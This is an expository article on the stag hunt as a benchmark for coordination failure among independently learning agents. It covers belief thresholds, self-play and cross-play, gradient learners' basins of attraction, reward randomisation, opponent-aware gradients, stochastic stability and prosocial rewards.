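# The stag hunt as a test of coordination failure in decentralised multi-agent learning

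## The game, self-play and beliefs about partners

The stag hunt is a game about whether to rely on other people. Two or more hunters each choose between hunting a stag, which they can catch only together, and a hare, a smaller meal that each can catch alone. The story comes from Rousseau's *A Discourse on the Origin of Inequality*, which describes early humans hunting a deer. Each man knew he had to stay at his post, but if a hare came within reach he chased it, and once he had caught it he "cared very little" whether his companions lost the deer. The philosopher Brian Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, treats the game as a small model of the social contract. He finds the same structure in David Hume's example of two men rowing a boat, where each man wastes his effort if the other stops.

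Researchers who build learning agents use the stag hunt because agents that learn separately can fail at it in two ways. They can settle on hunting hare, which earns each of them less than hunting stag together would. Or they can learn to hunt stag with each other and then keep expecting a new partner to do the same, even when it only hunts hare.

Four payoffs define the two-agent game. The table gives the payoffs to the agent that chooses the row, and the partner's payoffs mirror them.

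| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent hunts stag** | R | S |
| **Agent hunts hare** | T | P |

The letters R, T, P and S come from the study of social dilemmas in general. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) define them in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* as reward, temptation, punishment and the sucker's outcome. A stag hunt is a game in which R > T ≥ P > S.

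These inequalities give the game two stable outcomes. If both agents hunt stag, an agent that switches to hare gets T instead of R, which is less. If both hunt hare, an agent that switches to stag gets S instead of P, which is also less. Each outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither agent gains by changing its choice alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, T is larger than R and defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does, so two agents that both follow their own interest end up worse off than two that cooperate. In the stag hunt, the best choice depends on what the partner will do.

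### The belief threshold

How sure of the partner does an agent need to be? Let p be the probability, in the agent's estimation, that the partner hunts stag. Hunting stag then pays pR + (1 − p)S on average, and hunting hare pays pT + (1 − p)P. Stag is the better choice when the first sum exceeds the second, which rearranges to

p(R − T) > (1 − p)(P − S).

On the left is what stag gains over hare when the partner turns up, weighted by the chance that it does. On the right is what stag loses when the partner stays away. The two sides balance at

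p* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)),

and this is the belief threshold. Above p* an agent should hunt stag, below it hare. If both agents hunt stag with a probability of exactly p*, neither has a reason to change, so the game has a third equilibrium. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, leave it out of their analysis as extremely unstable, since the slightest shift in either agent's belief tips both towards a pure choice.

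Peysakhovich and Lerer use the payoffs R = 2 and T = P = 1 in their simplest experiments. If hunting stag alone gives S = −2, then P − S = 3 and R − T = 1, so p* = 3/(1 + 3) = 3/4. An agent should hunt stag only if it thinks the probability that its partner will do so is above 3/4.

The threshold is this high because wrongly hunting stag loses more than wrongly taking hare. An agent that hunts stag alone gets −2 instead of the 1 it would have got from hare, a loss of 3. An agent that takes hare when its partner hunts stag gets 1 instead of 2, a loss of 1. If the partner hunts stag with probability q, the wrong choice loses an average of |q − p*| × ((R − T) + (P − S)) per round, which with these payoffs is four times the distance between q and 3/4. An inaccurate belief therefore doesn't reduce the agent's expected payoff if it falls on the same side of p* as q. For example, an agent that puts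 the chance at 95 per cent when it is really 80 per cent will still hunt stag, which is the better choice.

Published stag hunts differ widely in how confident a hunter must be that the other will hunt stag before hunting stag is the better choice. In Skyrms's version, a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, a shared stag is worth 4, and hunting stag alone yields nothing. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, raises the lone hunter's payoff to 1. *The Price of Paranoia* (2026), which studies how agents keep cooperating while their partners are still learning, sets it at −5. The required probability is exactly one half in three other versions, from Leibo and colleagues, *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) and *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026).

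| Source | R | T | P | S | Loss from hunting stag alone (P − S) | Loss from taking hare beside a stag hunter (R − T) | p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skyrms | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| *The Price of Paranoia* | 5 | 2 | 2 | −5 | 7 | 3 | 0.70 |
| Garrido-Merchán | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Leibo and colleagues | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
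| *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |

The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten coined the terms "payoff-dominant" and "risk-dominant" for equilibria. The payoff-dominant equilibrium gives every player the highest payoff. In a stag hunt this is always both-stag, because R is the largest number in the table. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the better bet for an agent that knows nothing about what its partner will do and so assigns probability 1/2 to each action. Hare is therefore risk-dominant when p* > 1/2, and stag is risk-dominant when p* < 1/2. A footnote in Peysakhovich and Lerer reverses this condition, though their main text states it correctly. When p* is exactly 1/2, neither equilibrium risk-dominates the other. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function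 Approximation* nevertheless calls hare the risk-dominant outcome of its game, where the two mistakes reduce an agent's payoff by the same amount and p* is therefore 1/2.

Risk dominance predicts where certain noisy learning processes end up. In Garrido-Merchán's example, two agents take turns to reconsider their actions. Each usually picks the action that has the higher payoff against the other's current choice, but sometimes errs. With a moderate error rate, the pair is at both-stag 11.5 per cent of the time and at both-hare 85.3 per cent. When errors are almost eliminated, the share at both-hare rises to 99.995 per cent. Garrido-Merchán concludes that independent learners that keep exploring select the equilibrium most robust to a partner's mistakes, and that more data or a bigger network will not help. This is too strong as a general claim about learning agents, because the calculation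 covers one learning rule over unlimited time, whereas real training runs stop. Where gradient learners finish, for instance, depends on where they start. Skyrms reports the same result for whole populations, but also cites experiments in which people hunted stag despite the risk.

### Learning apart, training together

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that tend to come before high rewards. Its policy is the rule it has learned so far for turning what it observes into an action, or into probabilities for each action. In the two-by-two stag hunt, a policy can be a single number, the probability of hunting stag. Leibo and colleagues' agents moved about on a grid and needed a more complex policy. Each had its own neural network, which estimated how much reward would follow from each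 available action. The agent usually took the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally took a random one to explore.

In decentralised learning, each agent updates its own policy from its own experience, with no central controller and no access to the other agents' network parameters. It treats the other agents as part of its environment. Garrido-Merchán points out that this is accurate only if their policies are fixed, because agents that are also learning change in response to the agent's behaviour. Peysakhovich and Lerer describe how this mutual adaptation can undermine cooperation in the stag hunt. When hunting stag alone has a low enough payoff, a little doubt about the partner leads one agent to hunt hare. This gives its partner good reason to doubt it in turn, and both gradually settle on hare, the safe outcome.

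Whereas decentralised learning concerns who updates what, self-play concerns whom an agent learns with. In self-play, all the agents use the same algorithm and learn by playing with one another. MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, find it convenient because it gives anyone with a simulator an unlimited supply of training games, and they credit it with superhuman play in chess, Go and poker. The drawback is that the learner meets only the behaviour that its own kind of training produces.

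Cross-play tests for that drawback by pairing an agent with partners it did not train with. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of robots that must avoid colliding. Each training run settles at random on swerving left or right, which works perfectly within a run, but robots from separate runs crash half the time.

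Researchers usually measure the problem by running the same training several times from different random starting points and pairing every resulting agent with every other, as *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) describes. Pairs from the same run give the self-play score, and pairs from different runs give the cross-play score. A large gap between the two means the agents rely on arbitrary conventions from their own run.

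This measurement can fail in the stag hunt, however. Unlike left and right, stag and hare are not equally good, so separate runs can all learn stag without having to agree on an arbitrary choice. Their agents then hunt together at the first meeting, and the gap is zero even though no agent has been tested with a partner that hunts hare. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes a wider version of cross-play that pairs agents from different algorithms, but it too exposes a weakness against hare hunters only if one of those algorithms happens to produce one. To learn how stag hunters cope with such a partner, an experimenter has to include one deliberately.

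### Beliefs and habits

The threshold p* is a rule for an agent with a belief, and many learning agents do not have one in any literal sense.

Some agents hold explicit beliefs about their partners. The simplest case is fictitious play, an old learning rule in which an agent counts its partner's past choices, takes their frequency as its belief and chooses the best reply. More elaborate agents carry a partner model, a component that predicts what a partner wants or will do. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) describes the common form, in which the agent keeps a belief over its teammates' possible types, policies or goals and revises it as it watches them. Such agents can in principle adapt quickly to a new partner, though they may struggle with one that is still learning. An experimenter can also read out an explicit belief and compare it with what the partner does. If the two do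 not match, the agent has a false belief, and self-play among committed stag hunters is a good way to produce one.

The belief can be slow to correct. Suppose an agent with p* = 3/4 has counted 100 stag hunts by its training partners and no hares, and now meets a partner that only hunts hare. Its estimate stays above 3/4 until it has seen 34 hares, so it hunts stag alone 34 times, losing 3 each time. After 1,000 stag hunts in training, it would hunt alone 334 times. The longer training makes the belief about ten times slower to correct without making it more accurate about the new partner.

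Other agents store nothing about their partners. The networks in the experiments of Leibo and colleagues estimate how much reward each action will bring. Leibo and colleagues mention that psychologists and neuroscientists see this family of algorithms as a candidate theory of how animals form habits. If the partners of such an agent hunted stag 95 per cent of the time in training, then with R = 2 and S = −2 it will come to value stag at 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 2 = 1.8, against 1 for hare. It behaves as if it believed its partner to be 95 per cent reliable, and anyone who knows the payoffs can work out that number from the 1.8. But the agent has no belief about its partner, only a habit formed by past rewards.

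Peysakhovich and Lerer reason about explicit beliefs and say the same intuition applies to learners that use only the values of actions. That seems fair for predicting where training ends up, but it is less safe when a trained agent meets a stranger, because beliefs and habits change in different ways. Seeing the partner go after a hare is enough to change a belief, but a habit changes only through reward while the agent is still learning. Many tests fix the policy before the stranger arrives, though a fixed policy can still adapt if it has memory and learned in training to react to what it sees. Behaviour alone is also weak evidence of what an agent believes. An agent that hunts stag acts as if p were above p*, but it may have a different reward from the one the experimenter has in mind, or it may never have tried hare. Showing that the agent expected its partner to hunt stag requires inspecting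 its partner model.

### Why strangers are safe in chess and dangerous here

Self-play became well known through two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Suppose training brings two agents to an equilibrium in such a game, and a stranger then replaces one of them. The replaced agent's strategy was already a best reply, so the stranger cannot do better than it did. Because the payoffs sum to zero, the remaining agent is guaranteed to do at least as well as before. *Student of Games* (2021), a paper on a general game-playing algorithm, states that an equilibrium strategy "will not lose on expectation against any opponent".

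The guarantee holds only if training has reached the equilibrium, which it may not. Garrido-Merchán runs fictitious play on matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses heads at random half the time. After 20,000 rounds each agent has played heads 50.25 per cent of the time, so its average play is very close to the equilibrium. But at any given moment the agent's policy is to play either heads or tails with certainty, and a stranger who knew which could win every round. An engineer who saves only the final policy therefore does not get the guarantee, which applies to the policy averaged over the run.

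In the stag hunt, the argument fails at its second step. A stranger who hunts hare beside a trained stag hunter gives up R − T, which is 1 with the payoffs above. The stag hunter's payoff also falls, from 2 to −2, so it does not receive what the stranger gives up.

MacQueen and Wright measure this by an agent's vulnerability, which is the payoff it gets with its training partners minus the worst payoff that new partners could inflict on it. For an agent that always hunts stag, vulnerability is R − S, here 4. For an agent that always hunts hare, it is zero, because a hare hunter never gets less than P. Self-play can therefore produce an agent that is safe with any new partner, but only by ending at the poorer equilibrium. That safety comes from hunting hare, not from the self-play process, and the run with the higher training score produces the more vulnerable agents.

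Self-play can succeed even where success is not guaranteed. MacQueen and Wright note that programs based on self-play have beaten professionals at multiplayer poker, where the two-player guarantee does not hold. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), driving agents from five independent training runs did nearly as well with one another as with partners from their own run. However, the agents were all trained the same way, so the result is little evidence of how they would do with a driver whose habits are quite different.

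### What an exploiter gains

Papers on the stag hunt often call a partner that always hunts hare a defector or an exploiter. Leibo and colleagues, for example, describe the lone stag hunter as "being exploited by a defector". "Exploited" suggests that the hare hunter profits from the other player's choice, but whether it does depends on T and P.

When T = P, a hare hunter's payoff does not depend on what the other hunter does. With the payoffs used above, it is 1 whether the other hunts stag or hare. The stag hunter is hurt and nobody gains from it, which is close to Rousseau's picture of a man who does not mind what happens to the others. When T > P, the hare hunter gains from its partner's failed hunt. Skyrms suggests that this is because a hunter whose companion has gone after the stag has no competition for the hares. In the payoffs of Leibo and colleagues, the gain is 2, since a hare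 hunter gets 3 beside a stag hunter and 1 beside another hare hunter.

*Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* also sets T above P, by 1, but states that the game contains no exploitative strategy to guard against, because T is below R. The two descriptions use different baselines. A hare hunter whose partner hunts stag earns more than if both hunted hare, but less than if it had joined the hunt. In every stag hunt, the best reply to a reliable stag hunter is to hunt stag too. In zero-sum games, researchers measure a policy's exploitability by how much it loses to an opponent that plays the best possible reply. By that standard a committed stag hunter is not exploitable, since the best reply to it pays both sides R. It is still vulnerable to partners that hunt hare because they are confused, cautious or set in their ways, and who may not be trying to gain anything.

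The difference between T and P also affects how far one agent can trust what another tells it. When T exceeds P, an agent that intends to hunt hare gains by persuading its partner to hunt stag, so its promise to join the stag hunt is poor evidence of what it will do. It has no such incentive to lie when T equals P.

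## Two gradient learners in the two-by-two game

Self-play can teach agents to expect stag only if their training ends with both of them hunting it. For two agents that each follow the gradient of their own reward, a short calculation is enough to find how often this happens.

### Where the gradient changes sign

Policy gradient is a family of learning methods that nudge a policy in whichever direction raises its expected reward. Let one agent hunt stag with probability θ₁ and its partner with probability θ₂. The agent's expected payoff is

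U₁ = θ₁θ₂R + θ₁(1 − θ₂)S + (1 − θ₁)θ₂T + (1 − θ₁)(1 − θ₂)P.

The gradient is the slope of this payoff as θ₁ changes:

∂U₁/∂θ₁ = θ₂(R − T) − (1 − θ₂)(P − S) = D(θ₂ − p*),

where D = (R − T) + (P − S) and p* is the belief threshold. If the partner hunts stag more often than p*, the slope is positive and the agent learns to hunt stag more. If the partner hunts stag less often than p*, the agent learns to hunt it less. The agent's own probability θ₁ doesn't appear on the right-hand side at all, so even a keen stag hunter starts to give up when its partner is below the threshold. The agent needs no belief about its partner for this, because it estimates the slope from the rewards it receives.

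With R = 2, T = P = 1 and S = −2, D is 4 and p* is 3/4. The table shows two pairs of agents. Both agents in a pair update at the same time, each changing its probability of hunting stag by 0.1 times the slope of its expected payoff and stopping at 0 or 1.

| Updates | Pair that reaches stag: θ₁ | θ₂ | Pair that reaches hare: θ₁ | θ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
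| 2 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In both pairs, one agent starts with a probability of hunting stag above 3/4 and the other starts below it, so at first the higher probability falls and the lower one rises. In the pair that starts at 0.90 and 0.70, the lower probability passes 3/4 after one update, and from then on each agent is likely enough to hunt stag that the other has reason to do the same. In the pair that starts at 0.80 and 0.60, the higher probability drops below 3/4 before the lower one reaches it, and both agents end up hunting hare.

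The pair reaches stag exactly when the average of its two starting probabilities is above p*. Each update multiplies the sum of the two probabilities' signed distances from p* by 1.4 and the difference between those distances by 0.6, so the sum grows without changing sign while the difference shrinks. The starting averages in the two cases are 0.80 and 0.70.

An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which learning ends at that equilibrium. The stag equilibrium's basin contains the starts whose average exceeds p*. When p* is at least 1/2, these starts form a triangle in one corner of the square of possible starts, with an area of 2(1 − p*)². For p* = 3/4 the area is one eighth, so two gradient learners that start at random will end up hunting hare seven times out of eight.

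Most real policies store an unrestricted number and convert it to the probability θ with a logistic function, which multiplies the slope by θ₁(1 − θ₁). The slope still changes sign at p*, but the boundary between the basins becomes a curve, and an agent that almost always chooses the same action learns very slowly. If a trained stag hunter goes on learning beside a partner that only hunts hare, with the same payoffs and step size, it takes about 44 updates to fall from θ₁ = 0.9 to 0.5 and about 3,400 to fall from 0.999. Longer successful training therefore makes the correction slower, as it does for an agent that counts its partner's past choices.

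### How rarely policy gradient finds stag

Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, proved an early upper bound on how often gradient learners reach stag. They write ε for the ratio (R − T)/(P − S), so p* = 1/(1 + ε). If ε is below 1 and both agents start at random, policy gradient reaches stag with probability at most (2ε + ε²)/(1 + 2ε + ε²). Lowering S, the payoff for hunting stag alone, makes ε smaller and success rarer.

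Their bound equals 1 − p*², the chance that at least one agent starts above the threshold. If neither does, both slopes are negative and the pair cannot reach stag. But one agent above the threshold is often not enough, as with the pair that started at 0.80 and 0.60. The theorem is therefore correct, but its bound overestimates the share of starts that lead to stag. The table compares the bound with the exact share for the payoffs that Tang and colleagues use, R = 4, T = 3 and P = 1.

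| S | p* | Upper bound from the theorem | Exact share of starts that reach stag |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.857 | 26.5% | 4.1% |
| −10 | 0.917 | 16.0% | 1.4% |
| −20 | 0.955 | 8.9% | 0.41% |
| −50 | 0.981 | 3.8% | 0.07% |
| −100 | 0.990 | 2.0% | 0.02% |

At S = −10, the value in their introductory example, p* is 11/12. A pair of gradient learners would need about 215 fresh starts to have a 95 per cent chance of reaching the stag equilibrium at least once.

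Tang and colleagues also ran proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient algorithm, with S at −5, −20, −50 and −100 and ten random seeds for each. It rarely reached stag, and did so less often as S fell. The trend is consistent with the theorem, but the experiment tests the theorem only loosely. Ten seeds are too few to measure a success rate of a few per cent. The agents also played ten consecutive rounds and saw what both had done in the round before, so they could have learned to respond to each other, which the theorem doesn't allow for. Finally, a newly initialised network usually picks each of two actions about half the time. If these networks did, every run began well below the threshold, where following the gradient should lead to hare.

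### Training on the wrong payoffs

The remedy in the same paper is reward randomisation. Even when stag is hard to learn with the true payoffs, it may be easy to learn with different ones. The experimenter draws several payoff tables at random, trains a separate pair of agents on each, and scores every pair on the original game. The best pair then trains further on that game.

This works because a random table is quite likely to favour stag. Suppose each of the four payoffs is a random number between −1 and 1. In a quarter of such tables, stag gives the higher payoff whatever the partner does, and every pair learns to hunt it. In another quarter, hare always gives the higher payoff. In a further quarter, each agent does best by matching its partner, and on average half of the starts lead to stag. In the last quarter, each agent does best by doing the opposite of its partner, so one ends on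 stag and the other on hare. Both agents therefore learn to hunt stag in three eighths of cases, however low S is in the original game.

Seven random tables therefore give a 96 per cent chance of finding stag at least once. Tang and colleagues put the failure rate at no more than 0.6 per table, slightly below the exact figure of 0.625. Their proof assumes that agents which both start out towards stag will get there, which is false when each agent's best response is to do the opposite of the other. The error makes almost no practical difference. Once a pair hunts stag, it continues to do so in the original game, because the slope at θ₂ = 1 is R − T, which is positive.

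The method requires someone who can change both agents' rewards during training and score the outcome. An agent that learns on its own from the rewards it gets from its environment can do neither.

Tang and colleagues then studied larger games, where the basins cannot be worked out by hand. In Monster-Hunt, two agents on a five-by-five grid each earn 5 for catching a monster together, lose 2 for meeting it alone and earn 2 for an apple. Reward randomisation with further training consistently found a more rewarding strategy than six other methods did, including one that trained the agents on their combined reward. The best pairs met first, then went after the monster side by side.

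Training on the random tables also produced agents with different habits. Tang and colleagues used some of these to train a new agent with a memory, then tested it with others it had not met. With a partner that sought out joint hunts, it shared in 20.9 catches on average. With a partner that ate only apples, it ate 13.6 apples and met the monster alone 2.2 times. So an agent can learn to hunt with a willing partner and still avoid the monster when paired with an unwilling one, if its training includes both. The test partners were new to the agent, but its training had covered the same four habits.

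### Accounting for the partner's learning

An ordinary gradient learner ignores its effect on what its partner learns. When an agent hunts stag more often, it raises the partner's slope, and the partner then hunts stag more too. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents that account for this effect reach stag from more starting points. It used Meta-MAPG, an algorithm that Kim and colleagues introduced in 2021 to help agents adapt quickly. Meta-MAPG adds two corrections to the ordinary gradient. The own-learning term accounts for how an agent's current policy affects its own later updates, and the peer-learning term accounts for how that policy affects other agents' updates.

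A simplified version that looks one step ahead shows what the peer-learning term does in the stag hunt. With a step size of 0.1 and D = 4, a small increase in θ₁ raises the partner's next probability by 0.4 times as much. The agent's expected payoff rises with the partner's probability at a rate of θ₁(R − S) + (1 − θ₁)(T − P), which is 4θ₁ with the payoffs above. The correction to the agent's slope is therefore 1.6θ₁. For the pair that started at 0.80 and 0.60 and ended on hare, the ordinary slopes were −0.6 and 0.2. Corrections of 1.28 and 0.96 make both slopes positive, and the pair moves towards stag. In a stag hunt this correction never favours hare, because R exceeds S and T is at least P, so an agent is never worse off when its partner hunts stag.

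The measured effect is smaller than in that example but in the same direction. Shcherbinin and colleagues trained pairs from each point of a 21-by-21 grid of starting probabilities. Ordinary policy gradient reached stag from 27.0 per cent of the grid and Meta-MAPG from 42.6 per cent. The correction turned 72 of the 441 points from failures into successes and turned no successes into failures. Most of these 72 points lay along the boundary between the basins, where a small change of direction is enough to change the outcome. The 27 per cent depends on the payoffs, so it is a baseline for this comparison but weak evidence about stag hunts in general.

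To find out which correction was responsible, they ran each on its own over 100 seeds.

| Method | Runs that reached stag | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 27% | 19.3–36.4% |
| Own-learning term only | 27% | 19.3–36.4% |
| Peer-learning term only | 42% | 32.8–51.8% |
| Both terms | 42% | 32.8–51.8% |

The whole gain comes from the peer-learning term. The intervals overlap a little, but the methods shared the same seeds, and the grid leaves little doubt about the direction. Larger steps don't explain the gain. When Shcherbinin and colleagues scaled up ordinary policy gradient to match the size of Meta-MAPG's early updates, it covered only 27.2 per cent of the grid. Strengthening the correction increased coverage further, up to 62.8 per cent at the highest strength they tried.

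An agent with a permanent correction keeps trying to influence its partner, rather than simply maximising its own reward in the original game, so in principle it may settle slightly away from a true equilibrium. The proposed fix is to use the correction early, then switch it off and continue with ordinary policy gradient. Over 80 seeds, this reached stag 42.5 per cent of the time, against 41.25 per cent with the correction left on, so these results don't show that the fix was needed in the stag hunt.

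The results with neural networks are much weaker. The most demanding test was a kitchen game in which a counter separates two cooks and neither can make soup alone. Over 25 seeds, agents with only the peer-learning term had the highest average score, 4.77 against 3.10 for ordinary learners, but nearly all of that average came from one run that scored 117. The median score was zero for every method, and ordinary learners succeeded in more runs. When the correction switched off at a fixed time, no run learned the task. In the remaining environments, the methods either did equally well or all failed. Shcherbinin and colleagues call the signal fragile, and there is not yet good evidence that the gain in the two-by-two game carries over to larger games.

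The peer-learning term also requires the agent to estimate how its partner's policy will change, and therefore how the partner learns. This is easy in an experiment where every agent runs the same algorithm. An unfamiliar partner may learn differently or may have stopped learning. If it has stopped, hunting stag to encourage it achieves nothing.

### Making hare unstable

Another 2026 method, from Mahesh, Zhang and colleagues' *Metric-Based Equilibrium Selection in Noncooperative Differentiable Games*, reached stag every time. It keeps the payoffs as they are and changes how the agents turn gradients into steps. The hunters choose a degree of commitment to the stag, and an added cost makes each hunter's gradient zero at both equilibria. Before every update, the method multiplies the two gradients by a matrix that depends on the hunters' current commitments. This moves neither equilibrium,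 because the gradients there are zero, but it can change whether a pair near an equilibrium drifts towards it or away from it.

Mahesh and colleagues blended smoothly between two matrices, one that keeps stag attractive and another that makes hare repel nearby pairs. On a nine-by-nine grid of starting commitments, plain gradient play reached stag from 36 of the 81 starts and hare from the other 45. With the blended matrix, all 81 starts led to stag.

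The perfect score depends on strong assumptions. The designer must know where both equilibria are and decide in advance that stag is the right one. The matrix must also make each hunter's step depend on the other's slope. Mahesh and colleagues prove that no rescaling can make hare unstable in this game if each hunter may rescale only its own slope, which is all that agents learning from their own experience alone can do.

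The hunters in this experiment are also very unequal, with one giving the catch only 0.015 times the weight the other does, and the method needs some such inequality. Mahesh and colleagues prove in a lemma that no matrix of this type can turn an attracting equilibrium into a repelling one when each player's choice has the same effect on the other's slope. In the ordinary stag hunt, that effect is D for both agents because they face the same payoffs. Changing the steps might still enlarge the basin of stag there, but it could not make hare unstable. The method is best seen as a tool for an engineer who controls every agent in a system with known equilibria, such as a set of traffic conventions, which is the use Mahesh and colleagues have in mind.

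### Rare mistakes and tested beliefs

So far the starting point has decided the outcome, because nothing disturbs a pair of gradient learners once they have settled. Older work in economics studies players who keep making occasional random changes. Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, studied a population in which successful strategies spread but individuals occasionally change strategy at random. Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, had players choose the best reply to incomplete information about past play, again with occasional mistakes. In both models, as mistakes become very rare, the population typically spends almost all its time at one equilibrium. Economists call an equilibrium stochastically stable if the share of time spent there does not shrink to zero in this limit. In two-by-two games like the stag hunt, the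 stochastically stable equilibrium is the risk-dominant one, as in Garrido-Merchán's example with two agents.

The population leaves stag far more readily than it leaves hare because leaving stag takes fewer simultaneous mistakes. In a population of 100 with p* = 3/4, if everyone hunts hare, about 75 people must switch to stag by mistake at the same time before stag becomes the better choice for the rest. If everyone hunts stag, about 25 mistaken switches to hare are enough to make hare the better choice. When each person errs independently with a small probability, 25 simultaneous mistakes are far more likely than 75.

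A switch from stag to hare can be far more likely than the reverse and still practically never happen. If each person errs once in a hundred rounds, the probability that 25 particular people err together is one in 10⁵⁰, so a population that starts on stag will stay there for any practical length of time. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008), a working paper that reviews this research, notes Glenn Ellison's point that the waiting times can be extremely long. It also cites James Bergin and Barton Lipman's result that, with suitably chosen mistake rates, any stable state can be the one that survives. The prediction of hare therefore depends on mistakes being about as common when things go well as when they go badly.

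Yang and Wu (2025), in *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games*, drop that assumption and get the opposite answer. Each player holds an explicit belief about how often the other hunts stag, and usually chooses the action with the highest expected payoff under that belief. At the end of each long episode, a player may run a statistical test that compares its belief with what the other player did. If the two clearly disagree, the player replaces its belief with a new one drawn at random. If they agree, it normally keeps the belief, but still draws a new one with probability ξ^u, where u is its expected payoff and ξ is a small positive number, so a player with a higher expected payoff does this less often.

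Their stag hunt has R = 4, T = P = 3 and S = 0. With ξ = 0.1, a player whose belief has passed the test abandons that belief one time in 1,000 when both hunt hare, and one time in 10,000 when both hunt stag. As ξ shrinks, the ratio between these rates grows, and the players spend most of their time hunting stag. The general theorem is that learners of this type favour the equilibria in which the worst-off player does best. Learners may differ in how strongly their payoffs discourage exploration, which changes the outcome in some games but not in a stag hunt, because hunting stag together is the best equilibrium for everyone.

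This result directly contradicts the older prediction for the same game. The gradient example also uses this game, since subtracting 2 from all of Yang and Wu's payoffs gives R = 2, T = P = 1 and S = −2. In it, gradient learners reach stag from one in eight starting points, a population that makes rare, uniform mistakes ends up playing hare, and learners that test their beliefs and explore less when they are content end up playing stag.

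The models with continuing randomness disagree because they differ in what it takes to upset an equilibrium. In the models of Mailath and colleagues and of Young, an equilibrium's stability depends on the number of mistakes needed to upset it, which in turn depends on p*. In Yang and Wu's model, a single change of mind can upset either equilibrium. A player who explores may draw any belief, including one that leads it to act against its partner's expectations. The partner's belief then fails its own test, and both players start again with random beliefs. Stability therefore depends only on how often players explore, and players who are doing well explore less. Garrido-Merchán's conclusion that independent learners who keep exploring will select the equilibrium most robust to mistakes thus requires that they explore as much when hunting stag together as when hunting hare.

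*How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) extends the theorem to games that move between states and to players who see only noisy signals of what others do. It also applies the theorem to firms that repeatedly decide how much to produce. In the equilibrium that is best for the worst-off firm, the firms hold back production and earn more than they would under competition. The same learning rule that gets hunters to the stag therefore leads firms to collude, so whether the result counts as a coordination success depends on whether we consider people outside the game, such as the firms' customers.

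Belief testing can also correct false beliefs, but slowly. If a tester expected stag and met a partner that only hunts hare, its belief would fail the test, and it would draw new ones until it expected hare. But it keeps its policy for a whole episode, and episodes have to be long enough to make test errors extremely rare. With ξ = 0.1 and these payoffs, the test's error rate must be below 1 in 10⁸. If the closest wrong belief differs from the truth by 0.1 more than the test tolerates, Yang and Wu's formula requires about 7,600 rounds per episode. The tester would hunt stag alone in nearly all of them, losing 3 each time, while an agent that simply counted past actions, starting from 100 stag hunts, would have switched to hare after 34 rounds.

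## Two hunters on a grid, with shared rewards and gifts

Several of the remedies so far need control over how both agents learn, which a designer doesn't have when deploying one agent among other people's agents. Peysakhovich and Lerer asked what such a designer could achieve by changing only that agent's reward. They started with the two-by-two game and then moved the hunt onto a grid, where hunting stag takes a sequence of moves rather than a single choice.

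The five-by-five grid holds two agents, a stag and two plants, which take the place of the hare. Agents move one square at a time. Stepping on a plant earns 1 point, and the plant reappears elsewhere. If both agents step on the stag at the same moment, each earns 5 points, but an agent that steps on it alone loses points. Peysakhovich and Lerer varied the size of this penalty. The stag always moves towards the nearest agent, though it can never catch one that keeps moving away. The agents can therefore settle into hunting the stag together or into avoiding it and collecting plants.

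### A reward that includes the partner's

A prosocial agent learns from a mixture of its own payoff and its partner's:

Uᵢ = (1 − α)rᵢ + αrⱼ,

where rᵢ is the agent's own payoff, rⱼ is its partner's, and α is the weight on the partner's. An agent with α = 0 is selfish. Peysakhovich and Lerer call an agent with α = 1/2 fully prosocial and one with α = 1 selfless. In the two-by-two game, the belief threshold becomes

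p* = ((P − S) − α(T − S)) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

The threshold falls as α rises because the agent counts part of its partner's T as a benefit when it hunts stag alone, and part of its partner's S as a loss when it takes hare beside a stag hunter. With R = 2, T = P = 1 and S = −2, raising α from 0 to 1/2 lowers the threshold from 0.75 to 0.375.

For two gradient learners, the basin of stag now contains the starts where their probabilities of hunting stag add up to more than their thresholds do. The table gives the basin's share of all possible starts, with R = 2, T = P = 1 and α = 1/2 for a prosocial agent.

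| S | Both selfish | One prosocial | Both prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12.5% | 38.3% | 71.9% |
| −6 | 3.1% | 23.6% | 61.7% |
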